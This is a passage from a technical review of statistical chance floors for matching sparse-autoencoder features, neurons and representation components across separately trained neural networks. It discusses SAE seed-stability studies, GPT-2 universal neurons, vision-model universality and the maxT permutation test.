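According to the theory, doubling the number of candidates raises the median best match from 0.325 to 0.339. This shift of 0.014 is only about half the standard deviation of a single best-match score, but the test could detect it because each set contains many scores. Two random sets of 1,024 scores should differ by an earthmover distance of about 0.0015 from sampling alone, so the control's shift is nearly ten times the noise. A learned set at twice the noise level would be about 0.003 from random, much less than the shift from doubling the candidates.

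The lower peak also agrees with the predicted chance floor of about 0.32. A peak at exactly 0.30 would correspond to about 3,600 random candidates. The earthmover test would have detected a difference that large, so "near 0.3" is probably a rounded reading of the histogram.

The results were similar for source dictionaries of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 features and somewhat less close for 512. The researchers left out the 256-feature dictionary because only seven of its features scored below 0.5.

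They also searched for the 1,024 features in two other dictionaries, with 2,048 and 4,096 features. Most features scored close to 1 in both or close to 0.3 in both. The predicted floors for those searches are 0.30 and 0.31, so the lower group again scored at chance. Whether a feature had a counterpart therefore depended mostly on the feature itself, not on which larger dictionary they searched.

A feature that scores at the chance floor may still be meaningful. The researchers gave three possible explanations, but had no evidence to choose between them: the features might never activate, they might fit noise, or they might be meaningful features that the larger dictionary had missed. The closeness to evenly spread directions slightly favours inactive features, because features fitted to the data would probably concentrate where the activations vary most, while an inactive feature is unlikely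 to leave its random starting direction.

In other dictionaries, inactive features explain only part of the low match rate between seeds. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of SAEs that kept 256 features active on each token. In these SAEs, 69% of the features never activated, and only 3.4% of all features had a match at a cosine of 0.7 in both of the other seeds. Among the features that did activate, only about 16% had such a match.

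### Random baselines in later studies

Some later studies print a random baseline beside their best-match scores, so it is possible to compare both with the calculated floor.

Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, trained SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 features at each of six layers of a 512-dimensional model that generates molecules written as text. They then looked for each smaller dictionary's features in the larger ones. Average best-match cosines ranged from 0.406 to 0.940, against random baselines of 0.151 to 0.166. The exact density predicts average best matches of 0.160 for 4,096 candidates and 0.167 for 8,192.

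The reported baselines are slightly lower than predicted, and they differ between layers by more than sampling error would explain if both dictionaries were random. Comparisons that share the same larger dictionary also have almost the same baseline. Most likely, Varadi and colleagues compared random vectors with each layer's learned dictionary. When learned features cluster together, they cover parts of the sphere thinly, which lowers the typical best match of a random vector. The lowest baseline for 8,192 candidates is 0.157, which is what about 3,000 evenly spread candidates would give.

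The average best match can be far above the random baseline even when many features match only by chance. In the first layer, 4,096 features had an average best match of 0.406 among 8,192 candidates, more than twice the baseline. But only 22.7% of them had a match above 0.9. If those features matched almost perfectly and every other feature scored at the baseline, the average would already be about 0.35. A histogram is needed to tell whether this layer had two peaks like the 2023 experiment.

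Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, found decoder directions barely distinguishable from random ones. They studied physics-informed networks, which learn to solve an equation by reducing the error in the equation. For each network, they trained three SAEs from different seeds, each with 512 features, on a layer of 128 neurons. They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximise the total cosine. The average matched cosine was between 0.265 and 0.270, compared with 0.255 for two random dictionaries.

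The baseline of 0.255 is reasonable. If several targets could share a candidate, the average best match among 512 random candidates would be about 0.265. One-to-one pairing lowers this average because some targets lose their best candidate to another target. The small excess in the learned dictionaries could arise without any matching features, because random directions spread over about 115 dimensions instead of 128 would produce it.

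Patil and colleagues conclude that the features' behaviour reproduces across seeds even though their directions do not. Each feature's activations correlated at 0.81 to 0.86, on average, with those of its best match in another SAE. However, they give a random baseline only for the decoder directions. The layer's activity had an effective rank (a measure of how many directions it uses) of 2.7 to 5.5, so activation correlations could be very high by chance. With five equally strong dimensions, the best of 512 random linear units would typically correlate with a target at about 0.96. SAE features set negative values to zero, which lowers this figure, but the reduction should be modest because about a third of the features were active at a typical point. Chance could therefore produce an activation correlation of 0.86 in this layer, but not a cosine of 0.86 between decoder directions.

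The theory contradicts the claim in *Feature Lottery?* (2026) that two random dictionaries with many more features than dimensions can be paired almost perfectly because each vector has so many candidates. For the paper's example, an SAE with 2,048 features in 768 dimensions, the chance floor is only 0.12. Reaching 0.9 by chance in 768 dimensions would take more than $10^{270}$ candidates.

The claim rests on a matched cosine of 0.895 between an SAE's random starting directions and its final ones. The paper's other explanation, that training moves the directions only a little, fits this measurement much better. That explanation also implies that two checkpoints from the same training run can match closely without having learned anything in common. Comparing SAEs with different starting directions avoids this problem.

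### Features that reappear across 96 dictionaries

Comparing two SAEs tests only once whether each feature reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of which were active on any token. For each feature in one reference SAE, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries in which the best-match cosine was at least 0.7. This reappearance rate averaged about 0.75.

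Few features were near the average. Roughly half reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 8% to 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call these two groups stable and unstable. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments. Removing them barely reduced the SAE's reconstruction quality, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

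The best match among 16,384 random candidates in GPT-2's 768 dimensions is typically 0.14, far below the cut-off of 0.7. This assumes that the features spread over the full space. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this spread using effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of a set's singular values, which describe how strongly the set extends in each perpendicular direction. For equal-sized sets, the effective rank was 0.80 to 0.81 of the full dimension for stable features and 0.59 to 0.65 for unstable ones.

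| Directions | Equivalent dimension | Chance floor, 16,384 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Full space | 768 | 0.14 |
| Stable features | about 620 | 0.16 |
| Unstable features | 451 to 498 | 0.18 |

Even in 451 dimensions, the probability that the best of 16,384 random candidates reaches a correlation of 0.7 is below $10^{-60}$. A large search over evenly spread directions therefore can't explain the matches, even if the features occupied a moderately smaller space.

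Effective rank only approximates the dimension that the formula needs. It underestimates the dimension for small sets. For example, a thousand evenly spread directions in 768 dimensions would have an effective rank of about 0.87 of the full dimension, not 1. It also falls too little when one direction dominates. If one singular value makes up 10% of the total and the other 767 are equal, the effective rank is still 0.71 of the full dimension. But the dominant direction holds about 90% of the squared length of the vectors, so most features would have high cosines with each other.

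The unstable features are better evidence against the idea that this kind of concentration produces most matches. They occupy a smaller space than the stable features, so they should match by chance more often, but they almost never reach 0.7 in 95 searches of 16,384 candidates each.

Lim and colleagues used a random rotation to test the effect of crowding. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the 512-dimensional Pythia-70m model and rotated one dictionary before matching it with another. The rotation preserves the angles between features within the dictionary, and therefore any clusters, but removes its alignment with the other dictionary. No pair reached 0.7 after rotation, whereas the average best match between the unrotated dictionaries was 0.79.

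The theory predicts this result however the features cluster. After a random rotation, each candidate's cosine with a given target follows the exact density for 512 dimensions, so the probability of any match at 0.7 is negligible by the Bonferroni bound.

A rotation also removes any tendency the two dictionaries share to favour the same strong directions in the activations. A stricter random dictionary would keep that tendency. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) generates suitable directions for a different purpose, by sampling from a normal distribution with the covariance of the real activations. If researchers used these directions as both targets and candidates, the best-match scores would reflect shared strong directions but not individually matching features.

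Lim and colleagues also have evidence that the matches are between individual features. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of a feature and its second-best match had a median correlation of at most 0.03. Such a large difference would be unlikely if the matched features merely pointed into the same strong region of the space. However, in both studies every SAE received the same data in the same order, which probably makes the dictionaries easier to match.

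#### What the unstable features have in common

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features covered a similar space across seeds, although they did not match individually. The strongest directions among one SAE's unstable features accounted for nearly as much of a second SAE's unstable features as the second SAE's own strongest directions did. They attribute this to the SAEs finding the same region but dividing it into features differently.

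In an experiment with artificial data in 32 dimensions, 80 of the 100 true features pointed in unrestricted directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

This result is slightly puzzling given the extreme-value calculation. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 about 25% of the time. With 20 random candidates in the plane, the best one would reach 0.7 in 99.7% of searches, so 20 arbitrary directions there would look almost perfectly stable. The learned features must therefore have pointed partly outside the plane, or only a few of them lay in it. Dividing a shared region differently does not by itself lower the match rate in a space this small, but it easily could in a region of several hundred dimensions.

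#### Random dictionaries as a test of other measures

Korznikov and colleagues used random dictionaries to test whether standard measures of SAE quality depend on the learned directions at all. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder weights, training the rest of the SAE each time. In a third version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The random versions scored close to fully trained SAEs on automatic interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 versus 0.72).

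Best-match scores would easily identify the version with a fully fixed decoder. The main experiments used 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, where a feature's best match in an independent random dictionary scores about 0.09 by chance. A high interpretability score therefore does not imply that a feature would reappear in another SAE.

They also measured best matches directly, using artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, where the chance floor is a cosine of 0.34. When every feature was equally common, one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, while another type found only three of the 3,200 at a cosine above 0.8. Both had the correct number of features and the correct average number active. A feature that exists can therefore lack a counterpart because the SAE failed to learn it.

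### Dictionary width

A wider dictionary offers more candidates and so raises the chance floor, but measured match rates often fall. The results of Varadi and colleagues show the two changes most directly, because they searched for the same 2,048 features in a dictionary of 4,096 and then in one of 8,192:

| Layer | Random baseline, 4,096 then 8,192 candidates | Targets with a match above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
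| 0 | 0.157, then 0.166 | 46.3%, then 46.6% |
| 1 | 0.151, then 0.160 | 79.3%, then 71.8% |
| 2 | 0.154, then 0.159 | 68.0%, then 49.2% |
| 3 | 0.157, then 0.162 | 58.0%, then 38.4% |
| 4 | 0.156, then 0.164 | 45.1%, then 27.3% |
| 5 | 0.151, then 0.157 | 35.1%, then 26.7% |

Adding candidates to an existing dictionary cannot lower a best-match score. The rates can fall here because the wider dictionary comes from a separate training run and may divide the same activations more finely. Suppose a broad feature points midway between two narrower ones whose cosine with each other is 0.5. Its cosine with each is 0.87, so if the wider dictionary contains only the narrower pair, the broad feature fails a cut-off of 0.9 but passes one of 0.7.

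The 2023 experiment varied the width of the source dictionary instead. More than 90% of the features in the 256-feature dictionary belonged to the upper group, compared with less than 25% in the 4,096-feature dictionary. The candidates always came from the same 8,192-feature dictionary, so the chance floor stayed at about 0.32 and cannot explain the drop in that share. The number of matched features rose from about 250 to at most about 1,000, but the number of unmatched features rose much faster.

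A wider source dictionary can have a higher match rate than a narrower one. In layers 1 to 5 of the molecular model, a larger share of features had matches among the 8,192 candidates when the source dictionary had 4,096 features than when it had 2,048 (60.7% versus 27.3% in layer 4). The 4,096-feature dictionary is closer in width to the candidate dictionary, which may have helped because their features would be more similar in breadth.

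When the two dictionaries have the same width, changing that width changes both the targets and the candidates. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained SAEs on a 512-dimensional model and reported that the overlap between seeds, at a cosine cut-off of 0.9, was 0.307 with 2,048 features and 0.198 with 16,384. The chance floor rises from 0.15 to 0.17 between those widths.

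The wider SAEs also kept more features active (32 rather than 25) and trained on more activations (200 million rather than 101 million). More active features usually mean less agreement between seeds. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), raising the number of active features from 32 to 64 at the same width reduced a measure of consistency between seeds from 0.78 to 0.70. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell from 62% with 32 active to 50% with 80 active, again at a fixed width.

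The wider dictionaries' lower overlap in Li's comparison could partly reflect less training per feature, so the two overlaps alone do not isolate the effect of width. The wider SAEs were trained for longer, which should have helped, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share increases with the amount of training data. But they also had eight times as many features, and on average they selected each one about 390,000 times during training, compared with about 1.2 million times for the narrower SAEs.

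Gerasimov and colleagues also compared dictionary widths across nine combinations of model and layer. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the stable share in seven of them, for example from 68% to 51% in layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B. The share rose in the other two, from 42% to 63% in layer 4 of Pythia-160M and from 34% to 39% in layer 4 of GPT-2. The same increase in dictionary size raises the chance floor only from 0.141 to 0.153 in 768 dimensions, the size of both GPT-2 and Pythia-160M.

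Peng and colleagues controlled for the number of active features by using source dictionaries with 128 active at every width. On activations from a Gemini model, 43% of features from the 512-feature dictionary had a match at 0.7 in every larger dictionary, compared with 59% for 4,096 features and 39% for 32,768. In their original dictionaries, with 32 or 64 active, the rates were 59%, 73% and 49%. The number of active features changed the match rate by up to 16 percentage points, but in both cases the rate rose and then fell as width increased. The comparison across widths is still not fully equal, because features from a wider source need matches in fewer larger dictionaries.

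## Best-match correlations between neurons of separately trained networks

Researchers match neurons across separately trained networks by correlating their activations on the same inputs. The best correlation expected by chance is harder to calculate than it is for decoder directions, because it depends on how strongly those inputs make the activations of unrelated neurons correlate.

### Early studies without a chance floor

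Li and colleagues matched each unit of an image classifier with the most correlated unit in the same layer of a second classifier. In the first layer, the best-match correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. They took the low correlations as a sign that some units exist in only one network, but did not compare them with the best-match correlations expected by chance.

A chance floor would probably have supported them. The first layer has 96 units, and the expected maximum of 96 independent chance correlations is about 2.5 standard deviations. That maximum would be 0.3 if the standard deviation were 0.12, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 70. First-layer units respond to small image patches, in which neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the effective dimension could easily be lower and the floor higher. Matches of 0.4 or 0.5 are harder to interpret, because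 they could be weak counterparts or chance.

The average match was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. The fourth layer has 384 units, more than the first, so its maximum correlation expected by chance would be nearly a fifth higher if individual correlations had the same spread in both layers. The number of candidate units therefore can't explain the fourth layer's lower average.

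*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) compares neurons across 18 models, most of them translating from English, using a layer of 500 neurons from each. A neuron's MaxCorr score is its largest absolute correlation with any neuron in any other model. Its MinCorr score is found by taking its largest absolute correlation within each other model, then choosing the lowest of these values. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) also ranks neurons by their best correlation with any neuron in another model.

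Bau and colleagues did not subtract a chance floor from either of their scores. They used the scores only to rank neurons, and subtracting the same floor from every neuron's score would not change the order. The ranking was informative, since erasing the top 50 neurons of an English–Spanish model lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3.

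However, the floor differs between targets. In the English–Spanish model, a word's position in the sentence explained 63% to 92% of the variance in eight of the top ten neurons by MinCorr. Position is the same for every model that reads the sentence, so these neurons correlate with any neuron that partly tracks position. This makes their floor high in every other model, so keeping the lowest of several best matches does not remove it.

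### Five GPT-2 models and a rotated baseline

Gurnee and colleagues included a baseline in their score. They compared five GPT-2 models that differ only in random seed. The medium-sized version has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in total. For each neuron in the first model, they searched all layers of each of the other four models for the neuron with the highest correlation. They computed the correlations over 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.

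The correlations exclude padding, newlines and the marker that begins each text. Including that marker would probably have produced almost perfect matches among the 105 neurons observed to respond to it.

For the baseline, they replaced the neurons of each layer in the second model with random mixtures. Each mixture is a weighted sum of all 4,096 neurons in the layer, with independent normal weights, which approximates a random rotation of the layer. There are as many mixtures as neurons, so both searches have 98,304 candidates. The excess correlation of target $i$ is the difference between the two maxima, averaged over the four partner models:

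$$e_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j r_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar r_{ij}^{(m)}\right) .$$

Here $r_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar r_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with mixture $j$. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled.

| Model | Neurons | Share with excess above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
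| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% |

(For GPT-2 medium they also give a count of 1,253 neurons, which is 1.27%.)

The number of candidates does not explain the differences in the share of universal neurons, because GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share. Model size can't be the whole explanation either, since Pythia-160M is as small as GPT-2 small but has nearly the same share as GPT-2 medium.

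Many of the universal neurons respond to the same word or letter as another neuron in the same model, so the number of universal neurons is also not the number of shared features.

### What the subtraction cancels

The spread of the baseline correlations has a simple form. Suppose neuron $k$ in a layer has variance $v_k$ and correlation $r_k$ with the target. A mixture with independent standard normal weights then has a correlation with the target that averages zero and has variance

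$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar r) \approx \frac{\sum_k v_k r_k^2}{\sum_k v_k} .$$

This is the average squared correlation between the target and the layer's real neurons, giving more weight to neurons that vary more. Each mixture has its own random weights, so the theory for independent candidates applies to the baseline almost exactly, even though the mixtures' activations are correlated.

Subtracting the baseline removes the effects of the number of candidates, the sampling noise, and the target's general tendency to correlate with the second network. Each target has its own baseline, which addresses the problem of position neurons.

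Mixing each layer separately also matters because, as Gurnee and colleagues found, neurons tend to have their best match at a similar depth. Suppose a target neuron's correlations have a typical size of 0.10 in one layer and are negligible in the other 23. Mixing within layers gives a baseline of about 0.36, but mixing all 24 layers together would lower it to about 0.09 by spreading the one relevant layer over every mixture.

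### What the subtraction leaves

The baseline depends only on the average squared correlation, but the maximum over real neurons depends on the largest one. A mixture of thousands of neurons has a roughly normal distribution of scores. Real neurons may have a much heavier tail, in which case subtracting the baseline leaves a positive excess even when the other network has no counterpart.

For example, suppose the target's correlations with real neurons have a standard deviation of 0.07 and exponential tails. The largest of 98,304 such correlations would typically reach 0.56, while the baseline would be about 0.30. Chance alone would therefore produce an excess of 0.26.

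An excess above 0.5 is stronger evidence of a true counterpart. With exponential tails, the best real match is about 1.8 times the baseline, so an excess of 0.5 would require a baseline of about 0.6 and a real correlation of about 1.1, which is impossible. An excess this large therefore requires a heavier tail, in which a few neurons correlate with the target far more than the rest do. A true counterpart would produce such a tail, but other causes are possible.

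Rarely active neurons are the main concern. Two neurons that are each on for 0.1% of tokens can have a correlation as high as 1 but no lower than −0.001, so chance correlations between them are asymmetric, unlike correlations with random mixtures. In Gurnee and colleagues' data, most universal neurons are rarely active. Their summed inputs are usually negative and occasionally very positive, with high skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). Other neurons usually have a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a normal distribution.

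Gurnee and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that each universal neuron responds to one specific thing. Inspecting the neurons supports this interpretation, since the most common type is active almost exactly when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. With 100 million tokens, a handful of shared tokens is also unlikely to have produced these correlations.

Two networks can both have a neuron for the same thing even if training doesn't favour that thing in particular. Universal neurons covered 18 of the 26 letters. If a second network had neurons for 18 letters picked at random, a letter neuron in the first would still have a near-perfect match 69% of the time. The two matched neurons would be active on the same tokens, but the match is weaker evidence that training favours those particular letters.

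Subtracting the baseline can also wrongly exclude neurons. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a target with a baseline above 0.5 can never have an excess above 0.5, even if the second network contains an exact copy of it. The rule therefore misses neurons that follow the strongest patterns in the text.

### The effective dimension behind the baseline

Gurnee and colleagues plot the distribution of the baseline but do not state its typical value. The exact density for random cosines converts each possible typical value into an effective dimension for the target. The table assumes that all layers correlate equally with the target.

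| Baseline maximum | Standard deviation of a single chance correlation | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 1,880 |
| 0.2 | 0.046 | 460 |
| 0.3 | 0.070 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 0.096 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 0.122 | 67 |

If one layer dominates, the search effectively has 4,096 candidates, and a baseline of 0.3 implies about 140 dimensions instead of 200.

Other facts about the model narrow the range. The medium model passes information between layers in vectors of 1,024 numbers. If neurons were linear and their inputs varied equally in all 1,024 directions, the baseline would be about 0.14. Real inputs vary less evenly, which raises the baseline, although the neurons' nonlinearity can lower it. The universal neurons have an excess above 0.5, so their average baseline must be below 0.5 and their effective dimension above about 67.

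The variation between partner models gives a rougher clue. For an average neuron, the best match in the most similar partner was only 0.049 higher than in the least similar one. The largest and smallest of four independent chance maxima over 98,304 candidates would differ by about 0.53 standard deviations of a single score. If most neurons' best matches were chance maxima, that standard deviation would be at most about 0.09 and the baseline at most about 0.39. These limits are only suggestive, because networks trained on the same text may vary less than independent draws.

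Throughout this range, the baseline is hundreds of times the sampling-noise floor of 0.0004, so the correlations between unrelated neurons come almost entirely from the shared text and what the networks learned from it.

### Averaging over partners

A single best-match score over 98,304 independent candidates has an expected value of 4.38 standard deviations and varies by 0.27. Averaging the best matches from four partners halves the variation to about 0.13 but leaves the expected value at 4.38, because each maximum is inflated before the average is taken. Removing the inflation requires subtracting a baseline that is inflated by the same amount.

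Keeping the lowest of the four, as MinCorr does, helps only slightly, lowering the expected value to 4.14. Keeping the highest, as MaxCorr does, raises the expected value to 4.67.

The small gap of 0.049 between partners is weak evidence that neurons have counterparts, because chance maxima would be this consistent too. With a baseline of 0.3, their typical gap would be about 0.04. Gurnee and colleagues take the small gap to mean that a neuron's correlation is consistently high or low across models. The gap was larger for the universal neurons, at 0.105, perhaps because the quality of a real counterpart varies between models.

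Averaging makes the threshold very strict against chance scores with normal tails. With a baseline of 0.3, the excess of a neuron without a counterpart would vary around zero by only about 0.013, and the largest excess among 98,304 targets would be about 0.06. The threshold of 0.5 therefore selects strong matches, and many weaker matches below it could also exceed chance. However, a tail that is heavy for one partner is probably heavy for all four, since all four process the same text, and averaging would not remove the resulting excess.

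A different rule accepts two neurons only if each is the other's best match. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses this rule with Pearson correlation and describes it as a filter that favours features whose shared signal is stronger than the interference in each model. The rule guarantees one-to-one pairs, but many pairs can pass it by chance. If two unrelated networks have $N$ neurons each and the scores are independent, a given pair is mutual when its score is the highest of the $2N-1$ scores that involve either neuron, which has probability $1/(2N-1)$. With $N^2$ pairs, we expect about $N/2$ mutual matches. Since about half of all neurons would find a partner by chance, the rule also needs a minimum correlation.

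### Matches across training checkpoints

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used the same rotated baseline in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* to follow five GPT-2 small models through training. They measured correlations on 5 million tokens after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, the last of which is three-quarters of the way through training. They scored each partner model separately, then averaged the shares.

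| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the matches were present by the first checkpoint. The share of neurons counted as matched depends far more on the correlation threshold than on training after that checkpoint, since each 0.1 increase in the threshold roughly halves the share. A result such as "5% of neurons are universal" therefore depends as much on the threshold as on the networks.

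Gurnee and colleagues found that 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 small exceeded the same threshold of 0.5, slightly less than in any of these checkpoints. Scoring partners separately probably contributes to the difference. At 300,000 steps, 5.6% of neurons had an excess between 0.4 and 0.5, compared with 3.3% between 0.5 and 0.6, so variation between partners lifts more neurons over the threshold than it pushes below it. Averaging over the partners first reduces this effect. The smaller sample of text does not explain the difference, because sampling noise from 5 million independent tokens would add only about 0.002 to the best match.

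More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at a later checkpoint, as were more than 90% of those in the last two layers. The label is therefore stable, but this does not test for chance matches. Both networks change gradually between checkpoints, so two neurons that were similar by chance would usually stay similar.

Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially. They report that doing the same to all the other neurons changed very little. This is hard to believe, because the others make up about 94% of the neurons, and the comparison may have used a smaller control group. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so removing them could have a large effect whether or not they have counterparts in other networks.

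### Noise, pixels and untrained networks

Random mixtures remove the individual neurons but keep everything else that the second network learned, so they cannot show how well networks would match if they had learned nothing. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*.

They matched components derived from each model's activations, rather than the neurons themselves. For each model, they calculated how similar its activations were for every pair among 22,248 photographs of objects. They then broke this table of similarities into 50 components, each of which gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. To compare two models, they paired the components one to one so that the total squared cosine was as large as possible. A component's universality score is its average squared cosine with its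 matches in all the other models, corrected for chance.

The correction is necessary because the cosine between two sets of nonnegative weights is never below zero. If two unrelated components each give equal weight to a random half of the photographs, their squared cosine is already 0.25. With only 50 candidates, the chance floor here comes mostly from this typical similarity rather than from selection.

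Mahner and colleagues set their threshold at the level that 5% of scores exceed when the photographs are shuffled. They subtracted this threshold from each score, rescaled the result so that a perfect match still scores 1, and set negative results to zero. Without the rescaling, a high baseline would make a high score impossible, as it does with excess correlation.

| Comparison | Average universality |
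|---|---|
| Random noise with trained models | 0.030 |
| Image pixels with trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks with trained models | 0.047 |
| Trained models with each other | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks with each other | 0.223 |

The noise control replaced a model's activations with normally distributed random numbers, so its score of 0.030 is an empirical chance floor. Mahner and colleagues explain that this score is above zero because 5% of chance scores pass the threshold and the rest count as zero. This can't be the full explanation, because those 5% would have to average 0.6 after the correction to produce an overall average of 0.030, and chance scores should exceed the threshold by much less. Another possible cause is that Mahner and colleagues used a single threshold per component for all partner models, although some partners have denser components and therefore higher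 chance scores. Whatever the cause, the other scores are best compared with 0.030 instead of zero.

The pixel control used components built from the 50 strongest directions of variation in the raw images. It scored no higher than noise, so the agreement between trained models does not arise simply because they all pick up the strongest linear patterns in the photographs.

The untrained networks had random weights and covered all 79 distinct architectures in the collection. They matched trained models slightly better than noise did. After subtracting the noise floor, their agreement with trained models was about a tenth of the agreement between trained models, so architecture and images together account for little of what trained models share.

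Yet the untrained networks matched each other about as well as the trained ones did. Random weights with the same photographs were enough to produce components that reappear from network to network, far above a floor based on shuffled photographs. A high best-match score between two networks is thus not enough to show that they learned the same thing. The low agreement between untrained and trained networks is what makes the trained result convincing. If trained models matched only because of their architecture and the images, they should have matched the untrained ones too. (The averages of 0.196 and 0.223 are not strictly comparable, because the trained set includes 25 models trained on narrow tasks, which had low scores.)

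Mahner and colleagues also tried dropping the one-to-one rule. Matching each component to its best candidate, even if another component had the same match, raised the scores by only 0.012 on average and barely changed their order. Without the rule, 43% of components were not the best match for any other. If 50 components were each matched at random to one of 50 candidates, 36% of the candidates would go unmatched, so a few components must have been the best match for many others.

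The same control would help with the GPT-2 neurons. Unlike random mixtures, untrained GPT-2 models keep individual neurons with their nonlinear outputs, so they would show how much of the excess comes from the nonlinearity. They would not settle the heavy-tail question, because a neuron with random weights sums many small inputs and is rarely as selective as a trained neuron that responds to a single word.

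## Testing an observed maximum against maxima from data with the match destroyed

Every calculated chance floor depends on assumptions about the tails of the activations, the number of dimensions they fill and the overlap between candidates. A researcher can avoid most of these assumptions by breaking the link between the two networks in the real data, repeating the whole search and recording the maximum correlation. The standard method of this kind is maxT, which Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described in 1993.

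### The maxT procedure

For one target, $M$ candidates and $n$ inputs, the steps are:

1. Correlate the target with every candidate and keep the highest correlation, $S_{\max}$.
2. Shuffle the target's $n$ activations, so that its activation on one input is now paired with the candidates' activations on another.
3. Correlate the shuffled target with every candidate and keep the highest correlation.
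4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles until there are $K$ shuffled maxima, $S^{(1)}, \dots, S^{(K)}$.
5. Count the shuffled maxima that are at least as high as $S_{\max}$, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : S^{(k)} \ge S_{\max}\}}{K+1} .$$

If four of 500 shuffled maxima reach the observed one, $p$ is (4 + 1)/(500 + 1), or about 0.01. Adding one to each count includes the real pairing as a possible arrangement, so $p$ is never zero. If the real pairing is no different from a random one, the observed maximum is equally likely to take any rank among the $K$ shuffled maxima and itself. A $p$-value of 0.05 or less then occurs at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the activations and however few inputs there are.

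Each shuffle takes as much computation as the original search. Gröger and colleagues found that the 5% threshold stabilized after about 50 shuffles, and they recommend at least 200.

### Why the correlations among candidates survive

Shuffling the target is equivalent to applying one shuffle to all the candidates together. The candidates' activations therefore stay aligned with each other and lose only their alignment with the target. Over all possible shuffles, each candidate's correlation with the target averages zero, and the covariance between the scores of candidates $j$ and $k$ is exactly

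$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_j, r_k) = \frac{\rho_{jk}}{n-1} ,$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between the two candidates on the real inputs. The shuffled scores therefore have the same correlations as the candidates. An exact copy of a candidate gets the same score as the original in every shuffle, so it never raises the maximum.

The researcher doesn't need to estimate an effective number of candidates, and Halle and colleagues showed that the formulas for it do not in general control the error rate. In the earlier example of 100,000 features that are really ten copies each of 10,000, the shuffled maxima give a 5% threshold of 4.41 standard deviations, the value for 10,000 candidates, instead of 4.89. If the researcher shuffled each candidate separately, the copies would behave like independent candidates and the threshold would rise to 4.89.

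Geneticists use maxT for the same reason. *Efficient permutation-based genome-wide association studies for normal and skewed phenotypic distributions* describes shuffling one trait among people while keeping each person's DNA markers together. The resulting threshold accounts for the number of markers, the correlations between them and any skew in the trait.

Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, prove that as the number of candidates grows, the maxT threshold becomes about as good as that of an ideal test that uses the true distribution of the chance maximum. The result has three main conditions: the candidates fall into many independent blocks, the largest block is small compared with the square root of the number of blocks, and few candidates are truly related to the target.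 The last condition is doubtful for networks that process the same text, because nearly every candidate has at least a slight real correlation with the target. The 5% guarantee does not depend on any of these conditions.

### Several candidates and many targets

The shuffled maxima can be used to judge every candidate, not just the best one. *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* defines a candidate's adjusted $p$-value as the probability that the largest chance score is at least as high as that candidate's score. According to Meinshausen and colleagues, even if the target has one true counterpart among the candidates, the threshold is still valid for the rest if each score depends only on the target and one candidate, as a correlation does.

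Testing many targets requires another correction, because among 10,000 targets with no counterpart, about 500 would have a $p$-value below 0.05. One option is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/501, and the procedure can accept targets at that value only if they make up at least about 4% of all targets. A study in which only 1% of units have real counterparts would need several times as many shuffles.

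### Shuffling tokens or whole documents

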